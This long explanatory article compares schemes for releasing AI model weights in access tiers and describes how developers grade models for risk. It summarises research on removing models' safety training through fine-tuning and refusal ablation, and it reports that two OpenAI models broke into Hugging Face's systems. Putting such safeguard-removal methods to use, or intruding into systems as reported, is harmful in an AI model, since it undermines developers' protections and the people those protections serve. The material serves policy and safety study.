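# Hosting AI model weights in access tiers: public download, gated download and access for vetted researchers

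## Model weights, model hubs and what an access tier controls

Access tiers are sets of conditions that people must meet before they can download an AI model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Developers have mostly had to choose between keeping the weights private and publishing them for anyone to download. Tiers add options in between, and the more a model could help someone planning serious harm, the more an applicant would have to show before receiving a copy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues for a scheme of this kind, and other groups have published their own versions.

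### Weights and the sites that distribute them

A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, describes the weights as the numerical values that determine which output a given input produces. During training, the developer runs the model on a huge number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights little by little to improve the outputs. The developer then stores the weights in files. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has about 405 billion weights at two bytes each, or about 810 gigabytes. A person can copy these files to a disk or send them over the internet like any other data.

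An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Most such models are not open source, although people often call them that. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, point out that most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, and that some, including Meta, attach restrictive licences.

Most people get open weights from a model hub, a website that stores models from many developers and lets people download them. The main one is Hugging Face. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that more than 18 million people use the site to share more than 3 million models, along with 500,000 datasets and a million applications. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the site is organized into repositories, which are folders with a full history of changes. A model's repository usually includes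 a "model card" describing the model's limitations and biases. A developer can also make a repository a gated model, which people can download only after the hub or the developer accepts their request.

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. Those figures date from September 2026, when Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang promised that the hub would continue to carry models from every developer. The deal has not yet closed, but is expected to do so in the first half of 2027 (Fortune, 2026). *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) says the US Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would let Nvidia gain control of a basic distribution point for AI. This matters for access tiers too, because the owner of a hub would probably run the gates and store the applications. Nvidia has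 published more than 500 models on Hugging Face, so it would be handling requests for its competitors' models alongside its own.

A hub that stored restricted weights would also be a target. DW reports that OpenAI said in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's data processing systems.

### What a copy allows

The usual alternative to releasing weights is hosted access, in which people use a model on a company's computers. They type into a chatbot or send requests from their own software through a programming interface (an API), and they receive only the output. The company can log their requests, filter the answers, close their accounts and quickly change the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company loses nearly all of these controls once others have the weights.

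A person with the weights can run the model where nobody else sees the requests. This helps hospitals and banks, which can use the model without sending patients' or customers' data to its developer. But it also keeps others from spotting misuse. The developer may supply filters with the weights, but the user can leave them switched off.

Running a large model is expensive, however. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated that Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eleven of Nvidia's H100 chips at its original precision, at roughly $25,000 a chip. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two reduces that to eight chips, which cost about $200,000 without servers. Users can also rent chips, and much smaller models trained to imitate large ones run on a personal computer. The price of hardware still keeps some people from using weights they already have, but it would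 hardly stop a well-funded group.

People who have a model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on additional data to adapt it to a task or change its behaviour. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing power than training a model from scratch. Some companies sell it as a hosted service, and researchers have used such services to remove the protections from closed models too. The company running the service can inspect the data and cut off a customer's access, but no company has that control over someone fine-tuning on their own machine.

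The most worrying use of fine-tuning is to remove a model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. This takes little effort. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 examples reversed techniques meant to make open-weight models resist misuse. Developers of such defences often report that they withstand thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues found that the best lasted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when other researchers attacked them. A step is one round of adjustments to the weights. An attacker might need only a few minutes and tens of dollars to overcome even a defence that lasted for thousands of steps. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it on harmless, commonly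 used datasets.

Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. These modified models are derivatives, meaning models made by changing another model's weights, and their makers can share them as easily as the originals. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says that downloaders can host and redistribute a model in ways that the original developer can neither see nor influence.

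### Why public release is permanent

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered only through hosted access. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model OpenAI released that August. They put its downloads from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month. If testers had found a serious flaw in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch to it.

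Removing a model from a hub makes copies harder to find, which Bengio and colleagues call a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. More determined people can get the files from anyone who kept them. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system without a central server, so no single site could have withdrawn it. Legal pressure may work somewhat better on the largest models since, as the NTIA observes, their users are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which can receive takedown requests.

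A developer that gives weights to fifty laboratories this year can still publish them next year if nothing alarming turns up, but it cannot restrict weights it has already published. This is the main argument for starting with restricted access, and it grows stronger as open-weight models become more capable. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of open-weight ones. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI found that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models on a test of hands-on biological knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to weapons.

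The value of the option to wait depends on the model. If a model could not help anyone do serious harm, it matters little that release is permanent, and a delay only keeps useful software from people who want it. Holding back a model also achieves less if an equally capable one is already public. The option lasts only as long as the fifty laboratories keep their copies private.

### Why researchers want the weights

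Much AI research requires only asking a model questions and reading its answers, and hosted access serves it well. But interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model, so they have to read the intermediate values between input and output, and often alter them to see what changes. Ordinary hosted services do not provide these values. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, independent groups had a rare chance to look inside a system close to the frontier. Casper and colleagues cite work by Goodfire, an interpretability company, as one result. Researchers have also shown in a proof of concept that tools for analysing a language model's internal computation can help evaluators find harmful behaviour. According to Bengio and colleagues, such methods remain uncommon, and nobody has yet shown that they are competitive with other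 ways of testing a model.

Safety testing is a more practical case. Suppose a developer removes texts about dangerous biology from the training data so that the model won't learn the subject. To find out whether the model stays ignorant, a tester has to try to teach it the missing material by fine-tuning it. O'Brien and colleagues ran this kind of experiment in 2025. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training the model, and the resulting models resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Bengio and colleagues report a tenfold advantage for filtering over defences added after training. However, O'Brien and colleagues' models could still answer questions about biological threats when someone supplied a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. And when another team tested a version of filtering on gpt-oss, it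 did not work. Outsiders can investigate such disagreements only if they have weights to attack.

Downloading a model also lets other researchers repeat a study years later, because the downloaded copy stays the same, whereas a company can alter or withdraw a hosted model halfway through a study.

Open-weight models also benefit people who are not researchers. Developers have adapted them to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking, and people in poorer countries can build on systems they could never afford to train. Restricted tiers serve these users worst. A university laboratory that passes the vetting gets nearly everything that public release would have given it, while a two-person company in a country with few research institutions may have nobody to vouch for it.

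### Four tiers and the work of a gate

Published schemes differ in the number and names of their tiers, but four tiers cover most of the range. In the public tier, anyone can download the weights without asking. In the click-through tier, the hub grants access automatically once a person signs in and accepts the terms of use. In the identity-verified tier, applicants must also prove who they are, for example with an official document. In the vetted-researcher tier, a reviewer considers the applicant's institution, purpose and ability to keep the weights safe before releasing them. Hosted access is not one of these tiers because the user never receives a copy of the weights.

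A gate can do up to three jobs, and arguments about gating often go wrong because the two sides have different ones in mind.

Gated download can deter people who are only curious, because filling in a form and accepting terms takes a little effort and suggests that someone may be watching. It will do much less to stop people with a firm purpose, and terms of use are hard to enforce once the files are on someone else's machine. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

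An access tier can let a developer identify who has its weights. The developer can then warn those people about a flaw, ask them to delete their copies, or work out who might be behind a leak. It could also put a distinct pattern, called a watermark, into the weights of each copy, though making watermarks survive fine-tuning and other changes remains an unsolved problem. All of this depends on users giving their real names, so a list of accounts opened with throwaway email addresses is of little use.

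Finally, a gate can keep some applicants from getting the weights. The click-through tier excludes almost no one, because whoever accepts the terms gets the files. An identity check excludes people who will not show a document and, if someone compares the names with a list, people on that list. Only vetting excludes applicants based on a judgement of what they are likely to do, and it will sometimes reject honest people.

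For a model that could help someone cause mass harm, the most important function of an access tier is exclusion, which works only if people who were refused cannot get the files from someone who was accepted. Restricted access therefore depends in part on whether the weights stay with their holders, the people and institutions authorised to keep a copy. One leak is enough to turn a vetted release into a permanent public one. The developer might not learn of the leak for some time, and would meanwhile keep refusing applicants access to a model that was already circulating.

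It depends equally on whether anyone can check applicants at the scale of a hub. As a rough estimate, if one in a hundred of Hugging Face's 18 million users applied for vetted access once a year, and each application took half an hour to review, the work would take 90,000 hours, or about 50 people working full time. A company that sold for almost $13 billion could pay for that. Half an hour is enough to confirm a name and a university post, but hardly enough to find out how a laboratory on another continent protects its servers. If a proper review took two working days, the same number of applications would need about 1,600 reviewers. The workload would be much smaller if only a handful of the 3 million models required vetted access, so the cost of checking people depends heavily on how a scheme grades the models.

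## Published proposals for tiers, and how they differ

The people who have proposed tiers agree that harmless models should stay public and that more dangerous ones should have stricter access conditions. They disagree about who should judge the danger, and about whether anyone outside the developer should ever hold a copy of the most dangerous models.

### The 2023 gradient of access

*How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, sorts the ways of releasing a model into seven levels, from least to most open. At level 0, nobody outside the developer can use the model. At level 1, the developer publishes a technical paper about it. Levels 2 and 3 are forms of hosted access, and at level 3 researchers also get some information about how the model works. At level 4, people must apply or register before they can download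 the model, and at level 5 anyone can download it. At level 6, the developer releases every component.

A working group then judged how six risks change along this scale, relying on its members' opinions where it lacked data. The group expected malicious use to rise with access. Brammer considered gated and ungated downloads only marginally different in risk, and she doubted that level 4 would prevent much malicious use, since gated files can leak. However, her level 4 covers everything from a free account to a case-by-case application, so it groups click-through, identity-verified and vetted-researcher access together.

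The gradient lists what a developer could do without saying which level suits which model. Later proposals try to supply that rule.

### A rule for biological tools

The most detailed rule is in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, January 2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The framework covers models trained on biological data, such as those that predict protein structures or design variants of viruses, and sorts them into four risk levels. What a user must show depends on the risk level and on whether the user wants the full model or only hosted access.

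| Risk level of the tool | To receive the full model | To use it through hosted access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 (low) | Identity and a legitimate affiliation | Nothing |
| 3 (medium) | Identity, affiliation and a reason to use the tool | Identity and a legitimate affiliation |
| 4 (high) | Identity, affiliation and a specific project that needs the tool | Identity, affiliation and a reason to use the tool |

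From level 2 upwards, users of a hosted tool must meet the requirements for downloading a tool one level lower. Someone who has proved their identity and affiliation can download a level 2 tool or query a level 3 one. Carter and Butchello ask less of hosted users because the host can still monitor them and cut them off. Hosting also helps biologists who lack the computers or programming skill to run the tools themselves.

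A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules is an example of level 1. A general model trained on proteins or genomes from across the living world is at level 2 if nobody has tested its output in a laboratory. Level 3 might include a model that redesigns adeno-associated virus, which doctors use to deliver gene therapy, to evade patients' immunity. The example for level 4 is a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked against new experiments on the effects of different variants. New experimental data, designs unlike anything in nature and usefulness across many organisms all raise a tool's level. No settled way to measure these factors exists yet, and many of Carter and Butchello's interviewees had judged the risk of their own tools case by case, with little guidance.

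An approved user may receive the weights even at level 4, but the licence at levels 3 and 4 should forbid passing them on. At level 2, holders may share a tool with other identifiable, legitimate users. For the riskier tools, a developer could require users to sign the licence instead of clicking to accept it, or keep the weights on a protected system that blocks downloads.

Carter and Butchello also note that if a tool's code and training data are public, a competent group with enough computing power can train an equivalent model without applying for the weights. Many biological tools are small enough to make this realistic, so a hub that gated only the weights of such a tool might provide very little protection.

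### Grading general-purpose models

A general-purpose model is harder to grade, since the same files may help with poetry, software exploits and laboratory work. In November 2026 the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which puts such models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer publishes the weights. The remaining risk must be acceptable even if someone fine-tunes the model to remove its safeguards.
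- **Yellow:** the developer restricts or staggers the release. It can give access to vetted researchers and auditors, gate the model for particular uses, or offer hosted access while it decides about the weights.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release until it has evaluated the model again.

To choose a zone, the developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society could withstand the harm. A release is unacceptable when the first three factors outweigh society's resilience. A model that finds software flaws could therefore be too dangerous to publish now but acceptable once the flaws have been patched. The framework also tolerates less risk from open weights than from hosted models, because derivatives without safeguards spread easily.

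The framework combines the four considerations into an overall judgement without assigning numbers, so two careful reviewers could put the same model in different zones. It also does not specify what a yellow-zone applicant must show. Z.AI released its own GLM-5.3 in stages before publishing the weights in August 2026, and Anthropic then argued that the published model posed a major risk of cyberattacks, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

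Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, would also leave most models public. When a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, its developer would offer downloads only to credentialed researchers who can keep the files secure, as some biomedical databases do. Other people could experiment with the model in sandboxes, isolated environments that don't give them access to its weights. The developer would not release a model if no arrangement made that safe.

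Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Until that happens, the proposed tiers have no defined boundaries. They also ask whether AI will eventually become too capable for any tier to be safe, which would leave most of the world without the strongest models, and they accept that this may be the safest outcome.

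### A top tier without weights

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) names its three tiers after what people use the models for. Tier 1, for learning, consists of deliberately limited models that anyone can download anonymously. Tier 2, for exploration, serves researchers and businesses. Its weaker models may have open weights. To use the stronger ones, people must register, prove their identity and accept terms, and these models may be available only through a gated download or hosted access. Tier 3 contains models at or near the frontier, which the public can never download. Vetted organisations use them under arrangements that let the operator log activity and revoke access, which in practice means hosted access.

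An evaluator rates each system on capability (*C*), autonomy (*A*), the consequences of failure in its field (*D*), and a combination of intended use and demonstrated safety (*S*). Each rating points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the system goes into the highest of them:

*T* = max(*T*<sub>C</sub>, *T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub>, *T*<sub>S</sub>)

A good rating on one axis cannot make up for a bad one on another. This rule stops a developer from getting a powerful model into Tier 1 by calling it educational. It also puts some harmless models in Tier 3, because any system offered for operational use in aviation or financial markets belongs there, however simple it is. Intended use is a poor basis for deciding who should receive weights, since the person who downloads them can use them for something else.

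Toh and Jain's safety rule could be stricter than it looks. If people have shown that they can remove a model's safeguards, the model gets the narrowest access its tier allows, or moves up a tier until its developer supplies better evidence. People have shown this for nearly every current open-weight model, so a regulator who applied the rule literally would put many ordinary models behind a gate.

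The schemes compare as follows.

| Scheme | Tiers | What sets the tier | Who decides | What an applicant must show | Do outsiders get weights of the most dangerous models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brammer | Seven levels of release | No rule; the levels describe options | Developer | Varies with the gate | No rule |
| Carter and Butchello | Four risk levels, each with two forms of access | Potential for biological misuse | Developer or hosting platform | From nothing up to a documented project | Yes, for an approved project |
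| *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* | Three zones | Likely harm after modification, weighed against society's resilience | Developer | Not specified | Not in red; possibly in yellow |
| Özcan and colleagues | No fixed number | Thresholds based on tests of dangerous capabilities | Safety institutes develop standards; developers run access | Research credentials and adequate security | Only if a restricted release is safe |
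| Toh and Jain | Three | Highest of four ratings | Independent evaluation body | From nothing up to a vetted organisation and purpose | No |

### Choices a hub would have to make

A hub that adopted tiers would have to decide whether to give each model one grade or a separate grade for each danger. Carter and Butchello cover only biology. Concordia AI and Z.AI draw separate red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, but crossing any of them suspends the whole release. That is hard to avoid with weights, because a security researcher who downloads a model to study its hacking skills also gets its knowledge of viruses. The gate therefore has to be strict enough for the model's most serious danger. Separate grades are still useful for choosing reviewers and questions, because a virologist's publications are little help in deciding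 whether that person should have a model that excels at breaking into computer networks.

A tier can depend on the model alone or on both the model and the user. Sorting only the models is simpler, and a hub can apply one setting to a whole repository. Sorting by both, as Carter and Butchello's table does, takes more work but gives people more ways to get access. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures: anyone can use a hosted version, while people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

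*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes putting the tiers inside the model. Everyone downloads the same weights, which normally behave as a public version. Authorised users also get a key, a compact set of instructions for rearranging the weights to produce a more capable private version. A hub would store one set of files and check people only when they ask for a key. The researchers have trained models of 180 million and 650 million weights this way, far smaller than the models that cause concern. A small key would also be easier to leak than hundreds of gigabytes of weights, and everyone who had downloaded the model would already have the hidden capabilities on their computer.

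The hub must also decide who makes the rules. When developers do, their commercial interests are hard to separate from safety. *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026) describes a family of three models. Anyone can download the one with 5 billion weights, while those with 10 billion and 27 billion require a licence or managed access. Hosted use of the largest has a waiting list. The developer describes these controls as proportionate to capability. But in 2024 Meta published a model 15 times the size of the largest one. Size is only a rough guide to capability, but the arrangement looks at least as much like a way to sell software as a safety measure.

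Developers also reach different verdicts on similar models. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Around the same time, DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure whether a model can help make such weapons, so both companies may have been right, but outsiders had no common test to check this.

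A hub could apply the same rules to every developer and employ trained reviewers, whereas small academic groups, with little money and high staff turnover, would struggle to run a gate for years. NTI plans to explore with technical partners whether to build such a platform for biological tools. But developers who dislike a hub's rules can publish elsewhere, and users who upload derivatives often drop the original model's restrictions. Some scientists may also distrust the hub. People told Carter and Butchello that a platform run by the US government could put off foreign users, and that researchers might hesitate to identify themselves for fear of intimidation or funding cuts.

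Toh and Jain would have an independent body grade the models, which seems right for the few near the top of the scale. The hub could then check the applicants, and developers could add conditions but not remove any. Someone would have to pay the evaluators and keep them independent of the hub and the developers.

### Whether graded hosting is worth having

The best argument for graded hosting concerns models that developers would otherwise keep private. When a model is too dangerous to publish, a restricted tier gives some outside researchers a copy of weights that none of them would otherwise see. When the developer would have published the model anyway, the same tier takes access away from everyone who fails the check or never applies. People who favour openness tend to have this second case in mind, and their objections are strongest there.

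One objection to restricting access is about power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88% of US companies' use of AI through programming interfaces. Hrant Kostanyan, who wrote it, works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models and stands to gain from the argument. In December 2026 the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* argued that activists need open weights to resist authoritarian governments. An identity check is a serious obstacle for these activists, because a list of users could endanger them if their government obtained it.

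Supporters of tiers can reply that files alone are of little use to people without the skill and equipment to run them, as Carter and Butchello observe. Kelkar (2026) makes a related point in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, that the open-source movement set out to free computer users but freed developers instead. This is only a partial answer. When weights are public, many companies can host the same model and compete for customers, so even people who never download it depend less on its developer. A gated model doesn't offer this protection unless those who hold the weights may host it for others.

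The objection that gates concentrate power is strongest when the gates are broad. If a scheme restricted thousands of models, whoever ran it would decide which universities, companies and countries could do ordinary AI work. If it restricted only a handful, activists and small businesses could use public models that, according to MIT Technology Review, trail closed ones by only a few months. They would still have no say over the restricted models, so the scheme would need published criteria and a way to appeal.

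People who defend computer systems complain instead that a vetted tier limited to well-known institutions would exclude many of them, while a capable attacker might still steal the model. Many defenders work for hospitals, local governments or small software projects, and would not impress a committee that judges applicants by their publications. Open weights let them inspect a model, adapt it and run it on their own machines during an attack.

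Supporters of tiers respond that public release gives attackers and defenders the model on the same day. Thinking Machines publishes open-weight models and thinks others should too, but its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes staged access first. Defenders would get hosted access before anyone else so that they could patch their systems. Vetted groups could then fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and vetted safety researchers would get access to its internal workings. The company might release the weights later if the evidence supported it. This plan suits Thinking Machines' business, since it sells hosted fine-tuning, but it also gives defenders a head start that immediate publication cannot. How much that helps depends on whether the small organisations get early access, or at least receive patches from those that do.

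Gating often prevents very little harm, and this objection should decide most cases. Before publishing its Inkling models, Thinking Machines ran its own tests, hired four outside organisations to look for dangers, and fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests. Even these versions gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open-weight models. When that is true, a gate inconveniences honest users while anyone with bad intentions downloads a competitor's model.

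This argument works well for models that follow others but badly for the model that goes first. It can also mislead when developers use it repeatedly, because releases that are each only slightly more dangerous than the last public model may together add a great deal of risk. Concordia AI and Z.AI therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as the latest release. A hub could help by comparing new models with a fixed baseline, such as the models that were public two years earlier, although gating a new model could not undo the earlier releases that had already raised the risk.

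When a model is the first with a given capability, gating it helps only until someone publishes an equivalent, which at the current pace may be only months. That delay is valuable when defenders can use it to fix software. Unless other developers hold back too, it is much less useful against biological threats, because building up vaccines and surveillance takes years.

Toh and Jain make the opposite objection, that restricted downloads are still too open for the most capable models. A developer can't recall weights from someone it should not have approved, whereas a host can close that person's account. If the model could contribute to mass deaths, that difference may justify refusing downloads even to excellent laboratories.

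Under hosted access, outsiders can examine the model only as far as its operator permits. Thinking Machines notes that working directly on open weights let safety researchers discover how shallow many models' refusals are. An operator might offer the same tools on its own servers, but it could also withdraw them from a critic. Toh and Jain acknowledge that their scheme concentrates capability in fewer hands, and they rely on access for vetted researchers and auditors to mitigate this. They also concede that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless of the rules. Hosted access removes the risk of leaks from outside holders, but the developer still has to protect its own copy.

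Carter and Butchello suggest a protected system where approved researchers could study a level 4 model's weights without downloading them. This narrows the disagreement, but the two sides would still have to agree on who runs the system. The critics' worry about independence remains if the developer runs it, while choosing a university or a hub means one more institution has a copy to guard.

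## Placing a model in a tier

All of these schemes depend on someone grading the model, and most of them leave the details of grading for later. The methods that developers and researchers have published suggest the following steps:

1. Choose the dangers that matter for this model, and write down in advance which results would lead to which tier.
2. Test the model as the developer intends to release it.
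3. Remove its safety training, train it further on the dangerous tasks, and test it again.
4. Run the same tests on the strongest models that people can already download.
5. Add a margin for what the tests may have missed.
6. Assign the tier that the most worrying danger calls for.

Few models need full testing before they are placed in a tier. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.AI, reserves the most intensive tests and outside audits for models that surpass the best closed ones, and accepts simplified tests for models well below that level. A hub with 3 million models would have to put nearly all of them in the public tier without testing them individually.

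### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

People who download a model's weights can strip out its refusals and filters, so evaluators need to know how dangerous the most harmful version would be. OpenAI tried to find out before it released gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could train an existing model further but could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

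The biology results show why the extra work is necessary. On a set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%, but it did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Fine-tuning made little difference to the model's hacking performance. The team tested this with 264 "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into deliberately flawed software to find a hidden piece of text. The original model had never refused these exercises, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as giving up early or wasting time on slow commands. In simulated computer networks, every version failed every task unless it received hints.

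OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how the company used these results. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the level it calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI published the weights after its internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned versions fell short of High. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as those versions.

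The method used to remove a model's refusals affects the test result. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of various sizes. Fine-tuning sometimes made the answers worse, but refusal ablation, which suppresses the internal activity associated with refusing, did not. A tester who tried only fine-tuning might underestimate the model. The difference between a model's dangerous capability with and without safeguards also grew with its size, so tests run with the safeguards on are most misleading for the largest models.

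Even a well-funded test can miss something. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that they did not try training the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. The fifth step adds a margin because attackers can keep trying for years after the release, with better tools than the testers had.

### Why downloads need a lower threshold

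Concordia AI and Z.AI weigh deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability against societal resilience. Threat sources include malicious users, careless operators and flaws in the model itself. Enabling capability matters most when it helps an attacker past steps that would otherwise stop the attack. Publishing the weights makes the environment harder to oversee, adds threat sources, and raises the relevant capability to whatever a well-resourced group could extract from the model. A downloadable model therefore crosses the threshold at a lower capability than a hosted one.

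Concordia AI and Z.AI divide potential threat sources into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to a model developer's. Even if only the last two groups can remove a large model's safeguards, ordinary users can download and run the modified version once a professional team publishes it.

Suppose a model can complete half of a set of attack tasks, and a hosting company's filters and account checks stop nine attempts in ten. The company's customers would succeed about 5% of the time, and people running the weights themselves about 50% of the time. A model that is safe enough to host could therefore be too dangerous to publish.

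Societal resilience is hard for a hub to judge. Concordia AI and Z.AI assess it for the society that receives the model, but a public download makes the model available in every country at once. A hub would have to choose whether to protect the least prepared countries or accept that some of them will be exposed.

### Comparing the model with its rivals

The fourth step measures marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider this approach sensible in general. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so comparing the danger of two models is easier than estimating the total danger.

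Ideally, evaluators would remove the safeguards from the rival models as well. Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to fine-tune all the rival models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. An underestimate would make gpt-oss look riskier by comparison, which is the safer mistake when deciding on a release. Hosted models are a poor baseline, however capable, because their owners can still ban customers who misuse them.

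Thinking Machines relied heavily on marginal risk when it assessed Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights that it released in July 2026, and Inkling-Small. Its internal tests covered weapons and cyberattacks, other kinds of misuse, and harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. It also gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to elicit dangerous skills in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines then repeated the weapons and hacking tests on versions of both models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests.

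Thinking Machines found that Inkling's dangerous capabilities were no greater than those of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make dangerous capabilities easier to use. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk, which would place Inkling in the public tier.

The conclusion is plausible because Inkling was not the strongest open-weight model. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling scored 63.8% on a test of tasks in a computer terminal, while GLM-5.2, which was already public, scored 82.7%. But the card has no scores for the weapons and hacking tests, so outsiders cannot tell how close the comparison was. The company also reports that it trained its modified versions only to comply, whereas OpenAI also trained its versions on biology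 and hacking. That would be a serious omission for a frontier model, and Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models improve.

### Grading biological tools

Specialised biological tools need a different method. Many of them design proteins or predict the effects of mutations, and have no refusals to remove. They are also hard to compare because a tool that designs toxins and one that predicts how viruses evade immunity have few tests in common.

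RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, graded AI biological tools in their Global Risk Index. According to Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index*, the team found 1,131 tools and selected 57 of the most advanced, covering eight categories such as protein engineering and vaccine design. The team scored each one on its maturity, its availability and any capabilities someone could misuse, then combined the scores. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 as Red, meaning high concern, and 15 as Amber, meaning they needed individual follow-up. The other 29 required no immediate action.

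These proportions do not apply to biological tools in general, since the team chose advanced ones. They do show that gating would come late for many tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that eight of the 13 high-risk tools (61.5%) were fully open source. It also cites a survey of 375 biological tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

A hub could use the index to decide which tools to examine first, but it should not turn the colours directly into tiers. The score depends partly on availability, which a tier would change. A tool might be Red partly because anyone can download it, then look safer once the hub has gated it, even though its capabilities are the same. The capability score alone would be a better guide for choosing a tier.

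Carter and Butchello adapt the index's eight categories for developers who lack the resources for a full assessment. A developer looks up the tool's type and considers how someone might misuse it. For a tool that predicts the properties of pathogens, for instance, the developer would ask whether it could identify changes that make a virus more virulent. The more plausible the misuse, the higher the developer places the tool on NTI's four-level risk scale.

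This method takes few resources but leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. RAND is building a calculator that would estimate risk from a tool's characteristics and release plans, but the estimate won't certify that the tool is safe. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) presents its own risk tiers as an aid to coordination, not a validated scoring system. It also notes that the same capability can belong in different tiers depending on the context.

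### How placement goes wrong

The most common mistake is probably testing too gently. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter open-weight code model with three downloadable models and found it no more dangerous. The code model solved 10 of 40 professional hacking exercises, while the others solved between 7 and 11.

However, Meta did not fine-tune any of the models to be harmful, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is weak for a model anyone can download, since one expert can publish a modified version for everyone else. The models also had only two basic tools and 15 minutes per attempt. Meta noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes offered general advice instead of attempting an exercise, so refusals may have lowered the baseline too. The decision to publish may still have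 been right for such a small model, but the tests are weak evidence of what an attacker could do with it.

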